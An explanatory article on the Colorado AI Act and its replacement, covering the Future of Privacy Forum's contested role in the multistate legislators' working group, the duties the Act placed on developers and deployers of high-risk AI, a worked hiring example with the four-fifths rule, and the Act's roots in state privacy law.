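# Stacey Gray and the Future of Privacy Forum on the Colorado AI Act and state algorithmic discrimination bills

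## Stacey Gray, the Future of Privacy Forum and the origin of the Colorado law

Stacey Gray is an American lawyer and Senior Director of the Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit organisation in Washington that studies privacy and AI law. In 2023 FPF helped bring together a group of state lawmakers who wanted to learn about AI. Two of them later drafted the bill that became the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205), the first broad US state law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, but it never took effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with SB 26-189, the ADMT Act, a law on automated decision-making technology that applies from 1 January 2027. On its *US Legislation* page, FPF describes the change as a shift from an algorithmic discrimination framework to one focused on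 transparency.

Gray worked on consumer privacy before moving to AI. The biography on the Future of Privacy Forum website lists a 2015 law degree from Georgetown, work on civil rights litigation as a student, and then years of work on online advertising, smart homes and the tracking of people across devices. Gray's early white papers covered that tracking (2015) and devices with microphones (2016). By 2020 Gray had turned to legislation, with comments to California's attorney general on the state's privacy act, an article on a privacy bill in Washington state, and testimony on 9 April to the US Senate Commerce Committee on the use of big data against the coronavirus. Before taking the AI post, Gray was Director of Legislative Research & Analysis, according to Lawfare's *Stacey Gray*, and in that role led FPF's work on federal and state privacy bills, according to The Org's *Stacey Gray*.

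People other than Gray produced FPF's published analysis of the Colorado AI Act. Tatiana Rice, Keir Lamont and Jordan Francis wrote the main paper, and Rice wrote or spoke for most of the rest. Gray's closest public connection to the subject is a session on AI in recruitment, hiring and employee management at FPF's annual Washington event on 10 June 2026. The agenda, Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF DC Privacy Forum*, lists Gray as moderator and panellists from Workday, LinkedIn, UKG and Dayforce. Garvin (2026), in *FPF's 2026 DC Privacy Forum*, reports no remark from Gray on Colorado. Rice moderated the panel on state AI law that day.

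### The working group and the two bills

The lawmakers' group began work in the summer of 2023. According to the legal blog Byte Back, it drew members of both parties from nearly thirty states, met seven times and heard from AI experts in many fields. Its organisers wanted to educate legislators and help them coordinate so that their states' laws would be compatible.

Accounts differ on who convened the group. When Polis signed the Act, FPF's staff wrote in *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* that FPF had. A week later, Rice (2024), in *Colorado Makes History with the Nation's First Comprehensive AI Act*, credited two Democratic senators, James Maroney of Connecticut and Robert Rodriguez of Colorado. Byte Back describes Maroney as leading the group and FPF as facilitating it. FPF's chief executive, Polonetsky (2025), wrote in *2025 May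 be the Year of AI Legislation* that several lawmakers had asked FPF to act as an independent facilitator. These accounts are compatible if the lawmakers wanted the group and FPF organised it, but the loose wording worked against FPF once critics began asking whose project the bills were.

Maroney and Rodriguez coordinated their drafting. Rodriguez was circulating discussion drafts by late autumn 2023. Maroney filed Connecticut's SB 2 in early February 2024, then revised it through several rounds of comment. Rodriguez filed SB 24-205 on 10 April. It largely followed the version of SB 2 at the time but added some provisions for Colorado, such as one allowing the state's attorney general to write rules.

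Colorado's legislators narrowed the bill before passing it on 8 May, the last day of the session and four weeks after Rodriguez filed it. Byte Back reports that they removed a section on general-purpose AI models and dropped criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services from the list of covered decisions. The Colorado bill, which copied Connecticut's SB 2, became law. SB 2 itself passed the Connecticut Senate on 24 April, but the House never voted on it because Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto.

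Polis signed the Act with misgivings on 17 May, and it was to apply from 1 February 2026. The legislature set up a task force in a companion bill to keep reviewing it. Some complained that Colorado had rushed, but Rice answered that the groundwork went back to 2023. That is fair about the drafting, since stakeholders had seen versions of the text for months, but the legislature had the bill for only 28 days.

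### The terms of the Act

*The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) sets out, with section numbers, the definitions that determined the Act's reach. If an employer bought software to score job applicants, the company that built the software was the *developer* and the employer was the *deployer*. The employer also became a developer if it deliberately and substantially modified the software in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. The Act covered only developers and deployers doing business in Colorado.

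Hiring is a *consequential decision*, meaning one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something, or on its cost or terms. The Act covered such decisions in eight fields: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The applicant's score is a *substantial factor* if the employer uses it to help make the decision and it can change the outcome. An AI system that makes a consequential decision, or is a substantial factor in making one, is a *high-risk AI system*. The Act's main duties applied only to these systems. A separate rule required that people know when they are dealing with an AI, and it covered any AI system meant to interact with consumers.

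The definition of AI was very wide, covering any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The law's reach therefore depended heavily on the phrase "substantial factor". Rice's slides for state legislators, Future of Privacy Forum's *Trends in U.S. State AI Legislation*, put that phrase in the middle of three possible thresholds. The highest threshold catches the fewest systems because it covers only AI that is the controlling factor in a decision, while the lowest extends to AI that merely facilitates one.

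Dean Ball, a critic of these bills, applied the phrase "substantial factor" to two cases in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, an essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional on 13 February 2025. In one, a business owner asks ChatGPT to filter résumés and then chooses among those that remain. In the other, the owner advertises a job on a social media platform, whose algorithms show the advertisement mostly to young people, or mostly to white and Asian men. Ball thought nobody really knew whether either counted. The first seems clearly to count under the Colorado Act's wording, since an applicant whom the filter removes has no chance of the job. The second is much harder to classify, because the algorithm acts before anyone has applied. In its January 2025 report, Colorado's own task force listed the definition of "substantial factor" among the points of firm disagreement. New York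 City's 2021 law on hiring tools used a tighter definition that covered little beyond AI that makes the final choice, and advocates complained that employers could escape it with a cursory human review.

Legislators also excluded from the high-risk category systems that perform a narrow procedural task or detect patterns in past decisions. They excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters and a dozen or so other technologies too, unless someone used them to make a consequential decision or as a substantial factor in one. Rice and colleagues acknowledge that this condition makes the technology list nearly redundant. They suspect that Rodriguez included the list to avoid the charge of overbreadth that California's privacy agency had faced over its draft rules on automated decisions.

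The Act aimed to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, which it defined as any condition in which the use of an AI system results in unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait such as age, race, disability, religion or sex. The word "impact" suggests that the Act covered disparate impact, where a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Rice and colleagues read it that way, and Polis disliked it enough to urge the legislature, in his signing statement, to focus on intentional discrimination. But the word "unlawful" may mean that Rodriguez intended only to confirm that existing civil rights law applies to AI. The definition excluded efforts to increase diversity and a company's testing of its own system for bias.

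### The dispute over FPF's role

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) states on its website that it "does not typically support or oppose particular bills". Polonetsky wrote in January 2025 that FPF did not push the lawmakers in the group towards any approach or draft bills.

Rice's public statements were warmer than that. When the Connecticut Senate passed SB 2, FPF published a statement in *Setting the Stage* in which Rice called the bill "a groundbreaking step towards comprehensive AI regulation" and looked forward to working with Maroney to refine it. The article on Colorado a month later praised the state as a trailblazer and named organisations that had received the Act well, among them IBM, Microsoft and Consumer Reports. None of this is a formal endorsement, and the word "typically" allows for exceptions, but few readers would have thought Rice indifferent to whether the bills passed.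 The July 2024 paper is less enthusiastic. In it, Rice and colleagues report that industry complained of uncertainty and that civil society groups feared the Act might weaken existing rights.

Companies supply most of FPF's money. Polonetsky puts the private sector's share at over 90 per cent, and according to Rice's slides, FPF's supporters include more than 220 member companies and five foundations. Ball wrote that the funders include nearly all of Big Tech as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, but added that this did not show that any of them backed the bills. According to the news report reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*, Workday openly backed the working group's efforts and faces a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by a hiring tool it sells. FPF also held federal grants, which became the most contentious part of its funding.

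By October 2024 the working group had grown to more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states, according to a press release that described FPF as a "neutral convenor" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Maroney chaired the steering committee, which chose the topics. Its members included Rodriguez, the Texas Republican Giovanni Capriglione and the Virginia Democrat Michelle Maldonado. In December the group's members said in a published letter, IAPP's *Open letter*, that they planned to release draft model bills by the beginning of January, and that a model by some members did not imply endorsement by the others.

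The attacks came mostly from people who wanted less regulation. In 2024, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California, Hold My Beer* that FPF "spearheaded" a multistate effort to regulate AI. On 24 January 2025, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's part in the bills, and Polonetsky replied that FPF was a neutral facilitator. In the February essay in Hyperdimensional, Ball called FPF and its working group the "proximate cause" of the bills' rapid spread. His argument was circumstantial. He wrote that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced such a bill, that the bills often shared identical language, that FPF's staff had published supportive articles, and that legislators had publicly thanked the staff. Ball also compared the Virginia bill with the European Union's AI Act and found four exemptions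 from "high-risk" status in almost the same words. Two of them also appear in Colorado's Act.

The textual comparison is the stronger part of this case. It shows that the drafters borrowed from Europe, but not that FPF did the borrowing. The claim about the steering committee is weaker, because only five of the committee's ten legislators came from Colorado or from a state on Ball's list of those considering similar bills. Alaska, Florida, Minnesota and New York are not on the list, although Ball had heard that more states would follow.

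Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, went further in an opinion article for Fox News (2025). He wrote that non-profits like FPF were "busy drafting state bills" to carry on President Biden's agenda, and that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three fiscal years. Neither his article nor Ball's essay includes a draft written by FPF.

Polonetsky responded on 25 February 2025 in a statement that FPF attached to the October press release. Polonetsky wrote that the federal money supported training on cross-border data flows and work on privacy-enhancing technologies, and that none of it paid for the working group or any other work on state legislation. Polonetsky added that FPF had played no part in Capriglione's Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank. Polonetsky also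 denied that FPF was trying to import European-style regulation, and agreed that such regulation would not suit the United States. In the same statement, Polonetsky announced that FPF would stop supporting the group because it did not want misperceptions about the group to spread to its wider mission.

The public evidence supports FPF on drafting, since no critic has produced a text that its staff wrote. The critics have the stronger case on neutrality in the looser sense, because FPF ran meetings for a group whose members had announced model legislation, and it reported in its 2024 review of state AI bills that it had "directly engaged" with policymakers on numerous proposals. The meetings were still open to other views. In January 2025 Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group, urged the lawmakers to ban algorithmic discrimination outright and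 to let individuals sue (EPIC, 2025), neither of which Colorado had done.

After the withdrawal, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Polonetsky on 7 April 2025 demanding documents. In the letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), Cruz pointed out that FPF had retitled a February 2024 press release about its federal grants. The original title had presented the grants as advancing Biden's executive order on AI, while the new one mentioned privacy-enhancing technologies instead. Cruz also wondered whether FPF had left the working group because of President Trump's orders of January 2025, which revoked Biden's order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants. The accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called FPF "a key player" in the creation of the Texas bill, a claim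 Polonetsky had already denied.

The change of title is awkward for FPF, and Polonetsky's February statement does not address it. Cruz's case about why FPF withdrew rested only on a question and the timing. FPF withdrew five weeks after Trump's orders, but also within two weeks of Ball's essay, so the timing fits Polonetsky's explanation equally well.

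## What developers and deployers had to do

The Colorado AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but it did not ban discriminatory AI. Most of the Act's other duties were steps a company could take to show that it had used reasonable care.

### The duty of care

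A developer had to guard only against risks from the intended and contracted uses of its system. In the text of the law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), this limit applies only to developers, although Rice and colleagues describe it as applying to deployers too. If an employer had bought a tool for ranking sales staff and used it to choose managers, the employer would have been responsible for the foreseeable risks of that use, but the vendor probably would not have been.

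A company that met every requirement in its part of the Act and any rules from the attorney general earned a *rebuttable presumption* that it had used reasonable care. The attorney general would then have had to prove that the company had been careless.

Rice and colleagues concluded that the Act probably did not impose strict liability, under which a company is liable for a harm however careful it was. They expected enforcers to apply a proportionality test and ask whether the company's precautions were reasonable, given the circumstances and the standards of its industry. They contrasted this with California's AB 2930, a 2024 bill that would have prohibited algorithmic discrimination outright. If a thoroughly tested tool still discriminated in a way nobody could have foreseen, its vendor would violate a ban but not a duty of care. *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*,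 from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes discriminatory results as themselves unlawful under the Colorado law. But the sections on developers and deployers contain only the duty of care, so FPF's reading is better.

A coalition that included the ACLU of Colorado, the state's AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports wanted the Act to ban algorithmic discrimination, not just require care to prevent it. In its slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the coalition argued that American law prohibits discrimination whether or not anyone took care to prevent it. It thought AI was the wrong place for a laxer rule, since one biased system can violate the rights of thousands or millions of people. But the Act left existing bans in place, stating that nothing in it affected rights or claims under other law. An employer that used an AI tool in a way that broke employment law would still have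 been liable under that law. The duty of care added an obligation for vendors, whose liability under the older laws was less settled.

In December 2024, three trade groups (the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce) drafted amendments to weaken these requirements in *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024). They wanted to limit developers' duty to known risks and to replace the presumption that a compliant company had used reasonable care with a rule that it "shall be deemed" to have done so. The attorney general could then no longer have argued that a company with complete paperwork had been careless.

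### Whether disparate impact should count

Governor Polis argued against covering disparate impact. He said that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct and that this one departed from them by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024).

The coalition replied that the Supreme Court had rejected an intent requirement fifty years earlier, presumably referring to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). That decision held that an employer could not use tests or diploma requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers unless they related to the job. The Court accepted disparate impact claims about housing in 2015. The coalition's statement is too broad, since a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause requires intent. But Polis's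 generalisation is wrong about jobs and housing, two of the Act's main subjects.

Looking at results is also practical because an algorithm can discriminate without anyone intending it. Bedayn (2024), in *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI's hidden role*, describes how Amazon trained an experimental hiring algorithm on old résumés, most of them from men. The algorithm then marked down résumés that contained the word "women's" or named women's colleges. A law confined to intent would probably have missed this.

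Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, urged Polis to veto the bill, partly because the source of a discriminatory outcome can't always be identified. The bias may come from the training data or from the person who approves the tool's output. Chamber of Progress preferred to strengthen Colorado's existing civil rights laws, which apply whether or not a computer is involved. The difficulty of tracing bias is a good reason not to blame a particular company too quickly, but it doesn't justify requiring proof of intent, which is usually harder to establish.

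The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, denied that the standard was new. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, CDT pointed out that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already thought both developers and deployers should be liable for the disparate impact of AI in employment.

### Developers

A company that buys a finished tool usually cannot see how the vendor trained or tested it. The Act therefore required developers to give deployers documentation covering the system's purpose and foreseeable uses, the type of data used to train it, its known limitations, and the tests and safeguards applied against discrimination. The documentation also had to explain how a person should use and monitor the system. Where feasible, the developer had to supply whatever else the deployer needed for an impact assessment, for instance through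 a *model card*, a short document on a model's performance and limits.

The developer had to list the types of high-risk systems it offered and summarise how it managed the risk of discrimination, either on its website or in a public inventory. It could withhold trade secrets and information whose disclosure would create a security risk.

The most disputed duty required developers to disclose risks of algorithmic discrimination discovered after a sale. A developer had 90 days to inform the attorney general and all known deployers and other developers of the system. The 90 days began when the developer learned through its own testing that the system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or probably had, or when it received a credible report from a deployer that the system had done so. Rice and colleagues note that this duty went beyond Connecticut's SB 2.

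Industry argued that developers could not police their customers. BSA (2024), a trade association for business software companies, wrote to the Colorado Senate that a vendor may have no ongoing relationship with a customer. It added that one customer's discriminatory use of a system does not make other uses discriminatory, so a warning would often be irrelevant to other customers.

The Act did not require developers to monitor their customers, so the first objection is weaker than it looks. Developers had to act on what their own testing found or what a customer credibly reported. The strength of BSA's second point depends on what caused the discrimination. If one employer set a foolish cut-off score, other customers learn little from a warning, but if the fault lies in the training data, they all need to know. Rice and colleagues add that a developer may struggle to tell bias against one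 person from an illegal pattern against a group. The Act did not define a "credible report", so developers would have had to make that judgment with little guidance.

Logan Cerkovnik, the founder of the Denver company Thumper.ai, told Route Fifty he worried that a bank might upload loan applications to a general-purpose language model, get into trouble, and then blame the company that supplied the model. The limit to intended and contracted uses gave the supplier some protection, especially if its contract forbade using the model for lending decisions.

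### Deployers

Deployers had to do more than developers. Each had to run a risk management programme that set out the principles, processes and staff it used to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. The programme had to be reasonable in light of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or a comparable standard. What was reasonable also depended on the deployer's size, the kind of system and the sensitivity of the data, so a regional retailer did not need as extensive a programme as a national bank.

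A deployer also had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Rice and colleagues group the contents under six headings:

- purpose, including the system's intended uses, setting and benefits
- risk, meaning any known or foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it
- data, including the system's inputs and outputs and any data the deployer used to customise it
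- testing, meaning the metrics used to evaluate performance, and the system's known limitations
- transparency, including how the deployer tells people that the system is in use
- monitoring, meaning oversight and safeguards once the system is running

The Act itself has seven items because it lists customisation data separately. A deployer had to supply only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and a deployer could use an assessment prepared for another law if it was similar enough.

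Deployers had to keep their assessments and related records for at least three years after they last deployed the system. They had to review each system every year to make sure it was not causing discrimination. If they discovered that one had, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. They also had to publish a summary of their systems and give individuals notices, reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal.

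### A hypothetical employer

Suppose an employer with 60 full-time staff buys a tool that screens job applicants. Two hundred people from each of two ethnic groups apply. The tool passes 100 people from the first group (50 per cent) and 60 from the second (30 per cent), so the second group's pass rate is 0.6 times the first's.

Before the sale, the vendor would have had to tell the employer how it had tested the tool for discrimination and what limitations it knew of. If those tests had shown a similar gap, the vendor should have disclosed the risk in its documentation. The employer would have needed a risk programme and an impact assessment, and its yearly review should have revealed the gap.

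The Act's definition of discrimination covered only *unlawful* impact, so the ratio would not have settled whether the tool was discriminating in the Act's sense. Federal employment law allows an employer to defend a test with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer had concluded that the gap was unlawful, it would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. Although the Act otherwise relied on the two companies exchanging information, it did not require the employer to notify the vendor. The vendor's duty to warn other customers would have begun only if the employer chose to report the problem to it or the vendor found the problem through its own testing.

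The Act set no numerical threshold for any of this. For employment tests, federal agencies adopted the *four-fifths rule* in 1978 as a rule of thumb. A selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To meet that threshold here, at least 80 people in the second group (40 per cent) would need to pass, 20 more than the tool passed. The rule is only a first check. With ten applicants in each group, five passes against three would give the same ratio of 0.6, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

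If the employer had only 40 staff and did not train the tool on its own data, it could have qualified for the Act's exemption for small deployers. The exemption would have removed several of the employer's duties without changing the vendor's.

| Employer's duty | 60 staff | 40 staff, exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Yes | Yes |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment and records | Yes | No |
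| Yearly review for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Public summary on website | Yes | No |
| Notices, reasons and appeals | Yes | Yes |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, the employer also had to use the tool as the developer intended, and if the tool kept learning, it had to learn from data other than the employer's own. If the developer had supplied a suitable impact assessment, the employer had to make it available to consumers. An employer lost the exemption once it had 50 full-time staff.

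Senator Maroney defended the similar exemption in Connecticut's bill by saying that small firms have limited resources and often buy hiring tools off the shelf. But off-the-shelf tools can still do harm, and Rice and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used such systems without adequate testing or monitoring. The coalition thought the exemption should not apply to a business that used AI on large numbers of people. AB 2930 came closer to that, exempting deployers from impact assessments only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year. The employer in the example had 40 staff and screened 400 applicants, and under Colorado's exemption it would not have had to check the results.

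### Who should test, and how

Deployers could choose how to test for bias. Rice and colleagues compare this with New York City's hiring law, which mandates particular auditing practices. Critics of that law said its standards were undeveloped or its metrics inappropriate, and Colorado's approach avoided that problem. Civil society groups answered that a company could pick a convenient test and declare itself fair.

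The wording of the Act gave these groups some reason to worry. In a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), the coalition praised impact assessments that "test AI decision systems for discrimination risks". The Act itself required an analysis of known or foreseeable risks and a record of any metrics used, and neither requirement clearly obliged the employer in the example to calculate the two pass rates. The coalition also wanted companies to test whether a tool was valid, meaning that it measured what it was supposed to measure. Rumman Chowdhury, former head of Twitter's AI ethics team, and several academics proposed accredited independent testers, according to Bedayn.

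Setting a fixed target can backfire. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a critic of the Act on the consumer side, acknowledged in the center's *Talking Tech with Grace Gedye and Matt Scherer On AI Governance* that efforts to equalise selection rates may make a tool less accurate, or worse at finding the best candidates from disadvantaged groups. New York's experience suggests that a prescribed audit achieves little if employers can avoid it. The coalition cited a study which found that companies had almost totally ignored the city's law, and blamed the law's narrow scope and weak enforcement. A sensible compromise would have been to require deployers to report selection rates by group without setting a pass mark. The attorney general could probably have done this by rule, since the Act allowed rules on the content of impact assessments.

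Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, argued that impact assessments belonged more logically with developers, which design products for expected uses, than with deployers. He suggested that deployers might begin by disclosing that they used AI in consequential decisions. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, was commenting on a bill to amend the Act, and he recommended a year's delay. He argued that so much software now contains AI that the duties would fall on many organisations unprepared for them. He warned that the deployers' duties, even as amended, would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

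Weiser was right about the numbers, since a single vendor may have thousands of customers, and one good assessment by the vendor could spare them much duplicated work. But in the example, the tool might have passed both groups at similar rates in the vendor's tests and produced the gap only with this employer's applicants and cut-off score. BSA, which represents developers, similarly wrote that deployers are generally best placed to know how a system is used, what it produces and what complaints it attracts. BSA thought both developers and deployers should carry out impact assessments. That division seems better, though a small deployer could reasonably have been asked to do little more than check its own results.

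### Enforcement and civil rights law

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice, with a penalty of up to $20,000. BSA welcomed exclusive enforcement because it would be consistent. The coalition wanted consumers and district attorneys to be able to sue as well, and argued that poor enforcement had already weakened state privacy laws. Weiser's testimony lends the coalition some support, since he was the attorney general and expected to struggle with the Act.

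A company facing an enforcement action had a defence if it had cured a violation that it discovered through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to comply otherwise with a recognised risk management framework, and it bore the burden of proof. If the employer in the example had spotted the gap in its yearly review and corrected the tool, it might have qualified. The Act did not define "cure", so it was unclear whether the employer also had to reconsider the people it had already rejected. The coalition wanted to confine the defence to inadvertent violations that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered.

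CDT worried from the start about how the bill would fit with existing civil rights law. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024, it warned that the bill could create contradictory standards for discrimination with and without an algorithm. It wanted the Colorado Civil Rights Division to have a say in interpreting the bill's terms.

Rice and colleagues asked whether the attorney general could bring two discrimination claims over the same conduct, one under the Act and one under civil rights law, and suggested that this might raise concerns about double jeopardy. The Act did not address the point directly. They also asked whether people could use information disclosed under the Act to support their own civil rights claims. The Act preserved those claims, so a rejected applicant could presumably have relied on a notice from the employer. Impact assessments would have been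 harder to obtain, because the public had no right to see the attorney general's copies.

Their third question was whether a company sued under civil rights law could use its compliance with the Act as a defence. The Act limits the presumption of reasonable care and the cure defence to actions by the attorney general, so neither would have applied in such a suit. A company could still have offered its assessments as evidence that it had taken the problem seriously, and a court would have had to decide how much weight to give them. Rice and colleagues expected that many of these questions might be settled only through litigation, but Colorado replaced the Act before any court could consider them.

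## Consumer notices, appeals and the debt to privacy law

In the hiring example, the screening tool rejected 240 of the 400 applicants. The Colorado AI Act entitled any of them who lived in Colorado to a notice before the decision, the reasons for it afterwards, a chance to correct incorrect data, and an appeal. Much of this came from privacy law, as did the way the Act divided duties between companies.

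### What a rejected applicant would have received

Before the tool helped to decide anything, the employer had to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk AI system. The notice had to state the system's purpose and the nature of the decision, describe the system in plain language, and give the employer's contact details. The employer had to provide the notice in every language it ordinarily used with consumers and in a format accessible to people with disabilities.

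California's AB 2930 would have required a more detailed notice than Colorado's law. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024) explains that the notice had to name the personal characteristics the tool measured, describe how they contributed to the decision, and summarise the latest impact assessment. An applicant in Colorado could have learned that software would score the applications without learning which characteristics it measured.

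An employer that rejected an applicant had to give them a statement of the principal reasons, including how and how much the tool had contributed, what type of data it had processed, and where the data came from. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act already had a similar requirement. Anyone who refuses a person credit, insurance or a job because of a credit report must tell the person and provide information about the agency that supplied the report.

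If the tool had misread an applicant's employment dates, the statement might have helped the applicant spot the mistake and use the right to correct it. The Act did not expressly require the employer to decide again once it had the right data, so the applicant would probably have had to appeal as well. But no applicant could have learned from a statement about a single refusal that the tool passed one ethnic group more often than the other.

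The appeal had to allow for human review if that was "technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life. Rice and colleagues thought companies and advocates might ask the attorney general to clarify both conditions. This employer should not have been able to rely on either, because a recruiter can read a résumé and a delay would not endanger a rejected applicant. Reading 240 résumés would have been expensive, but that would not have made human review technically infeasible. The bigger weakness was that the Act set no deadline for deciding an appeal and did not require the employer to keep the job open in the meantime, so an applicant could have won after someone else had started work.

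A separate rule in the Act would have required the employer to disclose that a chatbot on its careers page was an AI, unless this was obvious to a reasonable person. Rice and colleagues point out that the rule was broader than both Utah's 2024 law, which covered only generative AI, and a 2019 California law aimed at bots that mislead people. They read Colorado's rule as applying to any organisation with a consumer-facing AI system.

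The Colorado General Assembly's text supports a narrower reading. It placed the duty on "a deployer or other developer" and defined a deployer as a business that used a high-risk system. A shop that bought a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours was arguably neither. The employer in the example would have had to comply because its screening tool made it a deployer.

### The parts that came from privacy law

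Rodriguez sponsored the Colorado Privacy Act in 2021. In the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), Rodriguez recalled that Maroney then called him for advice on passing a privacy bill in Connecticut, and that the lawmakers' AI group grew out of such contacts. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer on the same programme, traced Colorado's privacy law to the Washington Privacy Act, a Washington state bill that Virginia had already used as a model. The Washington bill borrowed heavily from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

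These laws distinguish a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Most duties fall on the controller. Rice and colleagues compare deployers to controllers and developers to processors, because a developer usually has no direct contact with consumers and cannot ultimately control how a customer uses its system.

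The comparison works for the amount of responsibility but less well for the relationship between the companies. A processor follows the controller's instructions, while an AI vendor designs its product before it has met most of its customers. Under the Colorado Act, the vendor had to explain to the employer how to use the tool and also owed its own duty of care.

Impact assessments have a closer precedent in data protection assessments. Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a 2021 paper for state lawmakers, describes those in the GDPR and in Virginia's privacy act of the same year. The GDPR requires a company planning high-risk processing to describe it, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the safeguards. Virginia requires an assessment of profiling that poses a foreseeable risk of, among other things, "unlawful disparate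 impact" on consumers. A state privacy law therefore already included disparate impact, which Polis objected to in the AI Act, though only as a risk for companies to assess.

Virginia's assessments are confidential, but the attorney general can demand them during an investigation. Colorado's AI Act used a similar arrangement. According to Stauss, someone had suggested that companies file every assessment with the state, but the drafters dropped the idea because of the cost of storing and reading them all. Virginia also requires companies to weigh the benefits of the processing against its risks, whereas Colorado's AI Act required them only to describe both.

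The Act's list of covered decisions also resembles those in earlier privacy laws. The phrase "legal or similarly significant" effect comes from the GDPR and reached the AI Act through state privacy laws. Six of the Act's eight fields (education, employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance) also appear in Virginia's definition of the decisions that trigger its profiling opt-out, the right to refuse the use of one's personal data for profiling that feeds into such decisions.

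Colorado's privacy law has this opt-out too, and the AI Act required deployers to mention it in their notices "if applicable". It did not apply to the rejected applicant, because the Colorado Privacy Act's definition of a consumer, reproduced by Public.Law, excludes anyone acting as a job applicant. The AI Act counted every Colorado resident as a consumer but created no opt-out of its own, so the applicant could not have refused the screening and could only have appealed afterwards. Someone seeking an apartment might have had the right to opt out as well as to appeal, if the landlord was large enough for the privacy law to apply.

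Minnesota's privacy law, enacted in 2024, includes a right to challenge decisions based on profiling. A person can review and correct the data used in the profiling, have the decision re-evaluated, and learn what they could do to get a different result next time. Colorado's AI Act had no equivalent of this last right, which might be the most useful one to someone who expects to apply for many jobs. However, Minnesota's law does not expressly require a human to do the re-evaluation.

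| Law | Refusing in advance | Challenging the result | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Virginia privacy act | Yes, by opting out of profiling | No | No |
| Minnesota privacy act | Yes, by opting out of profiling | Yes | Not expressly |
| Colorado AI Act | Only through the separate privacy act | Yes | If technically feasible |

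The GDPR's protection is the strongest in this table, but it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a recruiter at the example company had looked at the tool's scores and made the final choice, the GDPR right might not have applied. Colorado's appeal would still have been available if the score had been a substantial factor.

### Exceptions and trade secrets

Many of the Colorado AI Act's exceptions also came from the Colorado Privacy Act. They let companies comply with other laws, cooperate with the police, defend legal claims, prevent fraud, recall products and repair technical errors. Rice and colleagues identify one exception the privacy law lacked, for research and testing before a system's release, and compare it to the European Union's AI Act.

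The trade-secret exception was the most contentious. State privacy laws commonly have one, but Rice and colleagues report that civil society groups strongly opposed it here as a potential loophole. The groups had good reason to treat the two settings differently. Someone who asks a company for their personal data usually wants facts about themselves, which are seldom trade secrets. An explanation of why a tool gave someone a low score is much more likely to reveal how the tool works, which is what its vendor most wants to protect.

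An employer that withheld a trade secret from an applicant had to say so and give a basis for withholding it. The vendor had no such duty to the employer. It could have withheld its scoring method, leaving the employer unable to explain the method to the applicant. The trade secret exception did not apply when the attorney general demanded a deployer's assessments, so the state might have seen more than the applicant, but only by requesting them.

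Under European guidance, as the Future of Privacy Forum summarises it, a company should explain in simple terms which characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it was relevant, without disclosing the code. Colorado's attorney general could have written a similar rule, which would have made it hard for a vendor to claim that the reasons for a refusal were secret.

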